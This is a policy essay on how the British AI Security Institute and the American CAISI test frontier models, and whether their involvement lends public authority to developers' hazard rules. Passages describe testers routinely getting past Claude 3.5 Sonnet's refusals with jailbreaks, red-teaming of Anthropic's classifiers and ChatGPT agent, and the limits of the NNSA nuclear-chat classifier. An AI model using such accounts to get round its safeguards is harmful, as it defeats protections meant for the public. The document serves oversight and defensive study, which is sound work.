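# Government safety institutes and the authority of AI developers' hazard rules

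## What the government testers are, and what a hazard judgment consists of

Some AI models can help a person break into computer networks or work with dangerous pathogens. The companies that build the most advanced models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, decide how much of that help the public may have, and they mostly apply the same decision to users in every country. Since 2023 the British and American governments have each run a body that tests such models, often before release, and advises the companies on safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Safeguards include trained refusals, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and limits on who gets access. The British body is the AI Security Institute, or AISI. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which took a longer name in autumn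 2026.

The companies, rather than either government body, write the rules about what is too dangerous to release, so it isn't obvious how the governments' involvement affects those rules. It might give them a partly public character. It might also give the people who live under them, most of whom are neither British nor American, a reason to accept them, or it might mainly pass one or two states' security worries on to everybody else.

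### The British institute

The British government founded its institute in November 2023, the month of the first international AI safety summit, as the successor to a government team called the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers explained why in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper they presented to Parliament. Most tests of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge, because a tester can't tell whether a model gives real help with a weapon without knowing what real help would look like. Ministers argued that only governments could run such tests.

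They also drew the institute's limits quite tightly. It would not be a regulator, it would bear no responsibility for release decisions, and its tests would not aim to designate any system as "safe". Companies would share information with it voluntarily. In practice this means that AISI cannot make a company hand over a model, and cannot hold up a release if the results are bad. (Whether Parliament should give it a legal power to test is a live argument in Britain.)

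The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and access to leading models before release. It also claims to combine "the authority of government" with the agility of the private sector. AISI has no power to order anyone to do anything, so it matters a good deal what kind of authority it could have.

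The institute was originally called the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the scope the UK government had originally given it, which had four areas to test: capabilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, the strength of safeguards, loss of human control over AI systems, and "societal impacts", which covered biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation and effects on democracy. The institute's present list of example research areas still includes manipulation, under the heading of human influence, but no longer includes bias, discrimination or privacy.

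That list is limited evidence because it only gives examples, and it also omits biological and chemical weapons, which AISI has certainly worked on. Kyle's announcement is better evidence. Together they make it fairly clear which harms the British government now wants its testers to look for, and unfair treatment of job applicants by a model is not a high priority.

### The American centre and its three names

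The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute the same week as the British summit. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that mostly writes voluntary technical standards for industry.

On 3 June 2025, under President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but promised that the centre would keep commercial AI systems secure. The US and UK institutes both dropped "safety" from their names within four months.

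The third name came from a change of vocabulary across the federal government. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The full text, printed in the Hindustan Times's *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, tells agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" on websites, in reports and in other non-statutory documents, but does not require them to alter historical documents. The order kept the existing definition, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* points out, so "super intelligence" covers whatever federal law already called artificial intelligence.

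NIST last edited its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the following day. By 12 October news reports were calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It was still CAISI in late July, when *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported its head's departure, so the name changed during the eleven or twelve weeks in between. The order is the obvious cause, but that is an inference from the timing and the wording. "CAISI" below means the centre under either of its two later names.

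The centre's work seems to have changed much less than its name. The tasks in SSTI's account of the 2025 renaming closely match those on the centre's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact with the federal government on testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on cyber attacks, biological risks and chemical weapons. It also assesses the AI systems of foreign adversaries.

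CAISI also has two tasks with no counterpart in the British founding paper. It is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and to help secure American dominance of international standards. The British paper set out a mission to minimise surprise "to the UK and humanity". Mission statements are easy to write, and Britain hoped to gain from its institute too. Still, the British mission extends to users in countries such as Kenya or Brazil, while these two CAISI tasks concern American interests.

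CAISI has no more power to compel developers than AISI has. Its agreements are voluntary, including those it reached with developers in 2026. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order's policy section describes working "collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026).

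*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, a November 2026 Associated Press report in La Nación, contrasts CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The highway agency drives cars into walls, shares the data with the public, and prescribes national standards for vehicle safety. CAISI's job is comparable to the crash testing but does not include setting national standards.

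The centre isn't well equipped even for the half it has. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. In April 2026 it hired a director and lost him within days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Bennet named NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as the acting head. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. In October the centre and two security agencies did issue ten voluntary practices for cases where AI agents escape their operators' controls, as Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes. But these are general advice to developers, and the public can't learn from them what the testers found in any one model.

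The centre's place in government has also become less clear. It formally belongs to the Commerce Department, but CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Four weeks later, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally, in a story that also ran as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Both accounts are thinly sourced, and they differ on how formal the arrangement is, but both describe a shift towards the White House. Critics in the AP report feared that political pressure might alter or mute the centre's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring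 it more influence, and perhaps more money.

### How developers write their own rules

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states in advance which capabilities it would treat as dangerous and what it would do if it found them. Its core is the hazard threshold, the level of capability at which a developer (or a government) says extra restrictions are needed.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and thoroughly revised it in April 2025. The revised version covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in cyber if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems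 without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it needs them during development too. An internal committee reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI also kept the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

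Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which uses a set of "AI Safety Levels" adapted from the levels used for laboratories handling pathogens. In the versions in force during 2025, a model reached one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would then have to apply stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model. In May 2025 it applied these measures to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, although it had not established that it had.

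The same versions of Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber attacks, but listed cyber operations as something to keep investigating. So in 2025 the same test result could have put a model over a threshold at OpenAI but not at Anthropic, without either company breaking its own rules.

### The four steps of a hazard judgment

That difference is easier to see once one takes the decision apart. A hazard judgment is a developer's decision that a capability is dangerous enough to restrict, and it has four steps:

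1. **Measurement**: finding out what the model can do.
2. **Threat model**: an account of who would use the capability, against whom, and what they could manage without it.
3. **Threshold**: the level of capability at which restrictions are due.
4. **Remedy**: the restriction itself.

In an invented case, a government tester builds a mock company network with no security staff watching. An intruder needs twenty steps to get from a first foothold to control of every machine. The tester gives a model ten attempts, and it completes all twenty steps in three of them. "Three in ten" is a measurement, though a rough one, since with so few attempts a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The tester then sends the result to two developers whose models happen to have performed identically.

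The first developer worries about criminal gangs that attack small firms. These gangs can retry after each failure, so the success rate for a single attempt understates the danger. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is 30%, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Few such gangs could carry out such attacks unaided. The developer's threshold is the ability to take over a weakly defended network without human help. It concludes that the model has crossed this threshold and restricts the relevant functions to customers whose identity it has checked.

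The second developer worries about hostile intelligence services. These services already employ people who can break into an unwatched network, and a clumsy failure may expose the whole operation, so the 83% means little to them. This developer's threshold is the ability to defeat well-protected targets. The mock network had no defenders, so the result doesn't meet that threshold, and the developer puts the model on general release with its ordinary safeguards.

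The tester gave both developers the same number and contributed nothing else to their judgments. Both read it correctly, but they disagreed about who the attacker is and how much extra risk is too much. Further runs of the test would not settle how much risk is too much, because that depends on what people should have to accept.

The division isn't perfectly clean, though. Someone had to decide that the mock network would have no defenders and that ten attempts were enough. Those choices favour one picture of the attacker, so a tester who picks what to measure has some influence on the threat model, even if nobody intends it. Testing can also affect the remedy, because AISI studies how well developers' safeguards prevent misuse, and a developer that learns its filter fails will probably want a better one. But reporting that a safeguard is weak is different from deciding which hazards need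 safeguards, and the official descriptions of both bodies leave that decision to others.

### Authority and legitimacy

A government that only measures hazards may still change the authority of the rule a developer then sets. Explaining how requires a few terms. Philosophers and political scientists have competing theories about most of them, but the working definitions can be fairly plain.

*Public authority* is the standing to make or back rules for others that comes from holding public office under law. A minister has it within the limits of the office, but a software company doesn't, however many people its decisions affect. Public authority differs from an expert's authority, which is the kind that makes it sensible to believe a good doctor. A government laboratory may have plenty of expert authority without any power to command.

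A *quasi-public rule* is a private body's rule whose content, force or credibility depends substantially on a state. A state can supply one of these without the others. It supplies content if government weapons scientists draw up the list of questions that a model must refuse. It supplies force if a company would lose federal contracts by dropping a safeguard. It lends credibility if customers trust a company's claim that its model is safe to release mainly because a government body tested it. There will be borderline cases of what counts as "substantially", but a courtesy briefing to an official the day before a launch surely isn't enough.

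*Legitimacy* has two senses that people often confuse. A rule-maker has descriptive legitimacy if people accept that it is entitled to make rules, and normative legitimacy if it is entitled to make them, whatever people believe. A survey could measure only descriptive legitimacy, because a whole population can be wrong about who is entitled to make rules. Government testing could plausibly raise the descriptive legitimacy of a company's rules, because an official stamp reassures people, without raising their normative legitimacy.

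### Five questions for each case

The cases from 2024 to 2026 differ a great deal, from a friendly exchange of test results to an order that took a model off the market. Five questions make them comparable:

1. Who set the threshold?
2. Who measured?
3. Who could overrule the developer?
4. What followed from refusing?
5. Who could see the result, and who could contest it?

The questions about the threshold and the measurement are separate because a state can do all of the measuring without setting any threshold, as in the mock network. It could also set a threshold that companies then apply to their own tests.

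Whether a tester can overrule a company is a separate question from whether the company can refuse the tester without consequences. Even if a tester has no legal power to overrule a company, refusing the tester's requests may hurt the company if the same government buys the company's products or controls its exports. AISI and CAISI can't compel anyone, but they belong to states that can, and CAISI's task list includes coordinating with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. A tester's legal powers may therefore be a poor guide to the pressure a developer feels when the tester asks for something. In other cases, a company may refuse a request without consequences, and cooperation is then voluntary in the ordinary sense.

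When a test is published, other researchers can check the method and critics can argue about the threshold. When the result stays between the developer and the government, they may well reach a better-informed decision, because they can discuss details of a biological or cyber test that would be dangerous to publish. But a user in a third country then can't tell whether the judgment was careful or merely convenient, and has nobody to complain to.

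## The first voluntary tests before release, 2024 and 2025

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release and would suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with the UK's AISI. NIST did not announce any requirement that the companies follow the suggestions.

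By Christmas 2024, the US and UK institutes had tested two models before release and published most of their findings. The models were an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The institutes called the tests joint, but each ran its own and they then shared the results, as MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) pointed out.

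### What the institutes tested

The institutes had access to a pre-release version of Sonnet for a limited period. Their staff first tried the tests on practice tasks, fixed faults in the set-up that made the model seem weaker than it was, and then ran the full tests. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the launch. The results became public on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release.

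The tests covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) compared Sonnet with its own earlier version and with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. This was a sensible choice, because the public could already use all three. A model that can do no more than its rivals adds little danger when it comes out, whatever its absolute score. (The catch is that each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next one.)

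In the cyber tests, the model worked as an agent, able to take a series of steps with software tools, and had to find a string of characters hidden in a target computer system. It had ten attempts at each task and got credit if it succeeded at least once. AISI rated the tasks by the skill a person would need to complete them. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, while a "cybersecurity apprentice" has worked in the field for one to three years.

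In biology, the US institute gave Sonnet five sets of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The model did clearly worse than human experts on three sets and about as well on a fourth. On the fifth, about DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts when it had software tools. The questions did not cover knowledge of biological weapons. AISI also had biology findings but did not publish them.

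Both institutes got past Sonnet's safeguards. The American testers used publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get round a model's refusals, and most of them worked. AISI added some of its own and found that users could routinely get round the safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* notes that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models, and that such safeguards are not a developer's only protection against misuse.

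The o1 test was smaller, and the institutes received a version of the model that had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, so they had to build workarounds. That version also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public version, and the institutes published no safeguard tests for it. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* shows that American security agencies were already taking part in a standards body's tests in 2024. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute with the cyber tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

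The main scores are below. They describe models of late 2024 and are no guide to current ones.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber, 40 public challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK cyber, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK cyber, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US test of improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
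| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Some of the gaps between models are only one task. Sonnet scored 36% on the apprentice-level tasks, against 29% for the next model, which is five tasks out of 14 against four. On the American cyber challenges, it solved 13 tasks and the best comparison model solved 14. The institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error, and later results support this. In December AISI scored the same released version of Sonnet at 46% on a set of 13 apprentice-level tasks, so the ten extra points presumably came from changes to the tasks or the set-up.

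The o1 figure in that row is even less reliable. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave 46% in their summary of the o1 cyber results and 36% in the detailed section, and NIST also gives 36%. But if a model either solves a task or fails it, a score of 36% is impossible on 13 tasks (solving four would give 31%, and five 38%), so the lower figure probably contains an error too.

The two institutes also ranked o1 differently. It scored ten points above the best comparison model on the American cyber challenges and ten points below it on the British apprentice-level tasks, partly because the American set included three cryptography puzzles that only o1 solved. By quoting just one of these government tests, a company could have accurately presented o1 as either a clear advance in hacking or a small step back.

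AISI's difficulty scale goes up to the skills of a well-resourced nation state, but its hardest cyber tasks were two levels below that, and only two tasks reached the level of a veteran expert. A developer worried about hostile intelligence services would therefore have learned almost nothing from the results.

### Why AISI would not certify

The institutes stated near the front of both technical reports that nobody should take the results as an indication of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They described the findings as preliminary and partial, and said the comparisons between models were not an endorsement of any of them.

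AISI explained its reasons in more detail in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post published before it changed its name. It thought the science was "too nascent" for tests to certify a system, meaning to give confident assurance that it is safe. Users with better instructions or tools may find abilities that the testers missed, and AISI didn't claim that its tests came close to showing the most a determined person could get out of a model. It was also unsure how well quick automated tests, which take a week or two including checking and reporting, predict the results of slower work with human experts.

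These are good reasons. A tester who sees a model take over a network knows the model can do it, but when a model fails, it may be incapable or the tester may have run out of time.

UK AISI also wrote in the post that outside evaluators will often have legitimacy because they are independent and have no conflicts of interest, and that their work supports public confidence. This is consistent with refusing to certify anything. But AISI wanted its tests to make people more confident in AI systems while declining to tell them how confident to be, which left the companies a good deal of room to do so.

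### How the companies cited the tests

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the safety document for the upgraded Sonnet, mentions the joint test twice. The second mention ends a description of Anthropic's own tests for catastrophic risk, just before the company concludes that the model does not need ASL-3 safeguards, the stronger protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic did not claim that the institutes agreed with this conclusion. The addendum includes none of their results, and readers in October had no way to look them up.

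OpenAI (2024) was a bit more careful. In its system card for o1, the safety document published with the model, it reported that the institutes had tested a version of the model but that the card did not include their results. The institutes published the results 13 days later. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced the tests with the phrase "as part of our continued effort to partner with external experts". They may have agreed the wording with the institutes, or OpenAI may have taken it from Anthropic's document.

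At least one publication took a mention like this for approval. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, Expands AI with 'Computer Use'* (7 November 2024) said that Anthropic had tested Sonnet with the institutes "to ensure" that it met the ASL-2 standard, the level below ASL-3. This describes two government bodies as checking Anthropic's compliance with its own policy, a role neither had claimed.

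One trade article is weak evidence, and other readers reached the opposite conclusion. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, found the results on biology and safeguards alarming and thought they showed how much the institutes' work mattered. Timing may explain most of the difference. Campus Technology wrote when the public knew only that a test had taken place, whereas the advocacy group had the institutes' report. If so, readers are most likely to mistake a test for approval in the weeks around a launch, which is also when most people pay attention to a model.

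A more careful reader might infer only that the findings can't have been too bad, since Anthropic released the model after the institutes had tested it and reported what they found. This inference has some merit, because weak safeguards matter less on a model that can't do much harm. If Anthropic judged Sonnet's abilities correctly, it could reasonably release the model even though testers had broken through its safeguards. But the reader is then relying on Anthropic's judgment of what counts as too bad. The institutes had given no opinion on that question and couldn't have stopped the launch.

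### The safeguard work of 2025

In 2025 the institutes spent more of their effort finding weaknesses in safeguards that the companies were still building. On 12 September both companies published accounts of this work.

The tests for Anthropic covered its "constitutional classifiers", the filters meant to stop people from getting dangerous help from Claude. Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that both institutes had tested several versions, some of them before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It gave the testers early prototypes, models with and without protection, internal documents and direct access to the classifiers' scores. The testers found a range of weaknesses, which Anthropic fixed, in one case by restructuring the safeguards instead of patching a single flaw. Anthropic also credited the institutes with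 showing where its threat models might need more evidence, so their influence extended slightly beyond measurement.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI examined ChatGPT agent, which can operate websites and a computer on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws that a sophisticated attacker might have exploited. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also describes separate work by AISI, which had been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May, including those in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The AISI and OpenAI teams met about once a week, and AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some findings by changing the product and to others by retraining its filters.

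These accounts are probably accurate in outline, since companies don't usually invent flaws in their own products. They are also decent evidence that the arrangement works. AISI had earlier listed the access it needed for good testing, including a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the ability to turn off safeguards, and regular technical discussions with the company. By 2025 both developers were giving it most of that access, and users everywhere presumably got better safeguards as a result.

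It is harder to judge how much the safeguards improved. OpenAI reported AISI's view that they had been "substantially strengthened" during the work, but that compares them only with where they started. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the product's launch, noted that outside testers had found vulnerabilities and OpenAI had fixed them, so it was unclear how hard it would be to find more. OpenAI partly answered this by writing that, towards the end of the work, finding a general way past all the safeguards took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably get a real attacker banned.

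In 2024 the institutes published their own reports, with their own disclaimers at the front. In 2025 the public learned what the government testers had found, and even what AISI thought of the outcome, from the companies being tested. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* thanked the companies for their access and referred readers to the companies' posts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, published on 25 September 2025, did much the same.

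There were good security reasons to keep the details of the weaknesses private, but they don't really explain why the general verdict had to come from OpenAI. Anthropic's page about its voluntary commitments now lists both institutes among the "independent organizations" that have tested its models. They are independent in the sense that Anthropic doesn't own or direct them, but they depend on its goodwill for access, and Anthropic reported daily contact with the testers at critical times. None of this shows that the testers went easy on anyone, and the number of weaknesses they found suggests otherwise. But AISI had rested its claim to legitimacy on independence, and outsiders now had less evidence by which to judge it.

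### The Ada Lovelace Institute's objections

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London, had objected in 2024 that AISI relied on access that companies gave voluntarily, that its evaluations were narrow, and that it had no power to act on what it found.

AISI more or less conceded the point about access, since its own list of requirements implies that testers can't do good work without the company's help. The 2025 collaborations show that companies will sometimes give that help generously, but they can also stop giving it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic released a new model in September 2026 without first giving it to AISI.

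The institutes were just as open about how narrow their tests were. In its early-lessons post, UK AISI defended this by saying it concentrates on the risks with the greatest potential for harm, and on areas such as national security where a government knows things that others don't. That's a reasonable way to spend a limited budget. When Kyle narrowed the remit in February 2025, Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Fortune (2025) that this risked leaving unaddressed "a whole range of harms", such as bias and loss of privacy, that the government had earlier promised to tackle through AISI. People in many countries meet those harms in ordinary life, and a good result on a hacking test doesn't show that a model avoids them.

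The most serious of the three objections is that AISI has no power to delay a release, and its answer to this one seems weaker. The science is immature, which is a good reason for refusing to certify a model as safe, because a certifier has to rule out dangers it may have failed to find. It is a much poorer reason for lacking the power to delay a release, because a tester needs only one sufficiently bad result to justify a delay, and seeing a model do something dangerous in a test is about as clear as evidence gets in this field.

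A better defence of voluntary testing is that companies might show testers less, and send lawyers to the weekly meetings, if they knew the testers could block a launch. Much of what AISI found in 2025 depended on access that the companies were free to refuse. But medicines regulators get a great deal of sensitive information from drug companies because the law requires it, and Britain had no such law for AI. It's hard to know whether AI testing would work the same way.

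### The five questions

The companies set the thresholds. Under the rules that OpenAI (2024) published with the o1 system card, it could release only models that it rated "medium" or below after safeguards were in place, and Anthropic wrote the definition of ASL-3. AISI believed that governments had a significant role in setting thresholds and had started to identify its own, but neither joint report contains any AISI thresholds. In its biological work in 2025, AISI still tested for misuse as OpenAI's policies defined it. NIST observed in its summary of the Sonnet test that what counts as a harmful request is often subjective, and that companies' approaches to it differ between jurisdictions, including between the United States and Britain. Given those differences, there is little reason to expect one company's definition to suit every country.

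The institutes did a real share of the testing, alongside the companies themselves and private evaluators. Nobody outside the companies could overrule the companies' decisions. Neither government had announced a penalty for refusing the tests, though a company that refused would have lost some free and very capable help, and perhaps some goodwill in Washington and London.

Outsiders could see and contest more of the results in 2024 than in 2025. In 2024 the institutes described their methods, showed their margins of error and used several public sets of questions that other researchers could run. A critic could find the discrepancy in o1's cyber score and complain about it. The 2025 accounts give an outsider much less to check. They also show that the American side had American industry in mind, because NIST described CAISI's task as protecting the private sector and American AI innovations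 from security risks. Foreign users of ChatGPT and Claude may well have benefited from the repairs, but neither the companies nor the institutes gave them any way to dispute what the safeguards should block.

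## Government specialists and the refusal of nuclear and biological questions

Deciding what a safeguard should block is easier for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. The United States has kept nuclear weapon designs secret since the 1940s, and a company can ask the agency that maintains the weapons which nuclear questions are dangerous. Biology has no comparable body of official secrets. Companies have mostly decided for themselves which biological questions to block, with a lot of help from private consultants and less from governments.

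### How the nuclear classifier works

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, has had a formal partnership with Anthropic since February 2024. That April, its staff began to red-team Claude, attacking the model to see what information it would reveal. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

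Anthropic doesn't run nuclear or radiological tests itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 explains that NNSA does the testing and shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company, and that Anthropic doesn't publish the results. Anthropic therefore relies on a measurement it can't fully inspect, which reverses the usual arrangement in which government testers depend on what a company lets them see.

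After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that tend to distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. The staff used it to build a classifier, which Anthropic announced in August 2025.

NNSA and Anthropic then tested the classifier on invented conversations, because NNSA couldn't share secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate a larger set, some harmful and some benign. Anthropic ran the set through the classifier and sent the scores to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process. The set contained more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic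 developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

The classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and mislabeled the other 5.2% as benign (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). It flagged no benign prompts, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct.

These are Anthropic's own preliminary figures, and the false-positive rate of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. A 5.2% miss rate gives 96.2% overall accuracy only if about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were roughly 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of benign conversations would make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in five.

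An error rate of 2% would matter a good deal in real use, because nearly everyone who mentions nuclear weapons is harmless. If 100,000 people discussed the subject and ten of them were dangerous, the classifier would flag nine or ten of the dangerous people, along with about 2,000 harmless ones.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as talk about the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing that it was running. Anthropic called this stage experimental and described the classifier as a monitor, so a flag apparently led to further review rather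 than an automatic refusal.

### The law behind the nuclear filter

Congress had already decided in 1954 that this kind of information should not circulate. The Atomic Energy Act of that year defines a category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified.

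Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out from public sources. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, a legal analysis from Princeton, Zhang and Henderson explain this doctrine and ask whether it applies to language models.

Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, somebody who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. Somebody who has reason to believe the data will be used for either purpose can get up to ten years. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

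The government did this in 1979, when a magazine called The Progressive planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on interviews and public material. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it brought together concepts that nobody had disclosed together before, and the judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction. Zhang and Henderson find the case relevant because language models also bring together scattered public information. They think a model that gave instructions for a nuclear bomb might well be communicating Restricted Data. A company that had publicly warned of this risk would also find it hard to deny that it had "reason to believe" harm could follow.

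The argument is plausible, but it relies on an analogy with a preliminary ruling that doesn't bind other courts. A company could also reply that it built a filter with NNSA's help because it did not want anyone to use its model this way. Still, I would be surprised if a lawyer advised a developer to test the argument in court. The statute gives developers a strong reason to cooperate even if nobody ever brings a case.

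The filter and the statute don't match exactly. The statute punishes people who disclose secrets, whereas the filter flags suspicious conversations. Restricted Data also includes some information about energy production, which the filter isn't supposed to flag. No law required Anthropic to build the filter, and other companies may copy the approach or ignore it. Anthropic chose to take part and contributed engineering, but Congress chose the purpose, and the agency that Congress made responsible for the weapons wrote the indicators.

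The government also has a legal duty to keep the public rule narrow. *42 U.S.C. § 2162* requires it to review Restricted Data continuously and declassify whatever it can publish without undue risk to "the common defense and security". A scientist who thinks the government keeps too much secret can at least complain to an agency that is legally required to review it. This is less reassuring to a scientist in Brazil, because the statute protects American defence, and the penalties depend on injury to the United States or advantage to another nation. Brazilians presumably don't want bomb designs to spread either, but they had no part in writing the rule.

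### What public law leaves open in biology

Public rules also cover biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its member states to develop or stockpile them, and American criminal law forbids private individuals to make them. A company that refuses to help someone build such a weapon is following a rule with about as much public backing as any.

These laws ban the weapons but, unlike the Atomic Energy Act, don't designate a body of knowledge as restricted. Biological research is "born in the open", to use Zhang and Henderson's phrase for ordinary information, and students and vaccine developers need much of the same knowledge as an attacker. The law therefore doesn't specify how much help is too much when a user shows no sign of bad intent, or how skilled a user a company should have in mind. Most of the hard cases depend on these questions about the threshold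 and the threat model.

Restricting information may also be the wrong approach. Zhang and Henderson raise this doubt even about nuclear weapons. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public sources and concluded that the government should put stronger safeguards on plutonium. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if AI models can reconstruct nuclear secrets for anyone, governments might do better to concentrate on later steps toward a weapon than on the information.

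This argument seems weaker for biology. A nuclear bomb design is useless without material that states guard closely, while biology has no single ingredient that is so hard to get. Lack of knowledge and skill is therefore a larger part of what stops an attacker, and a model might supply some of both. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle which questions a model should refuse.

### Claude Opus 4 and the evidence for ASL-3

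In May 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. The evidence for the decision was mixed, and no single score was decisive.

In one trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the group with the smaller Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an improvement over the internet group by a factor of 2.53.

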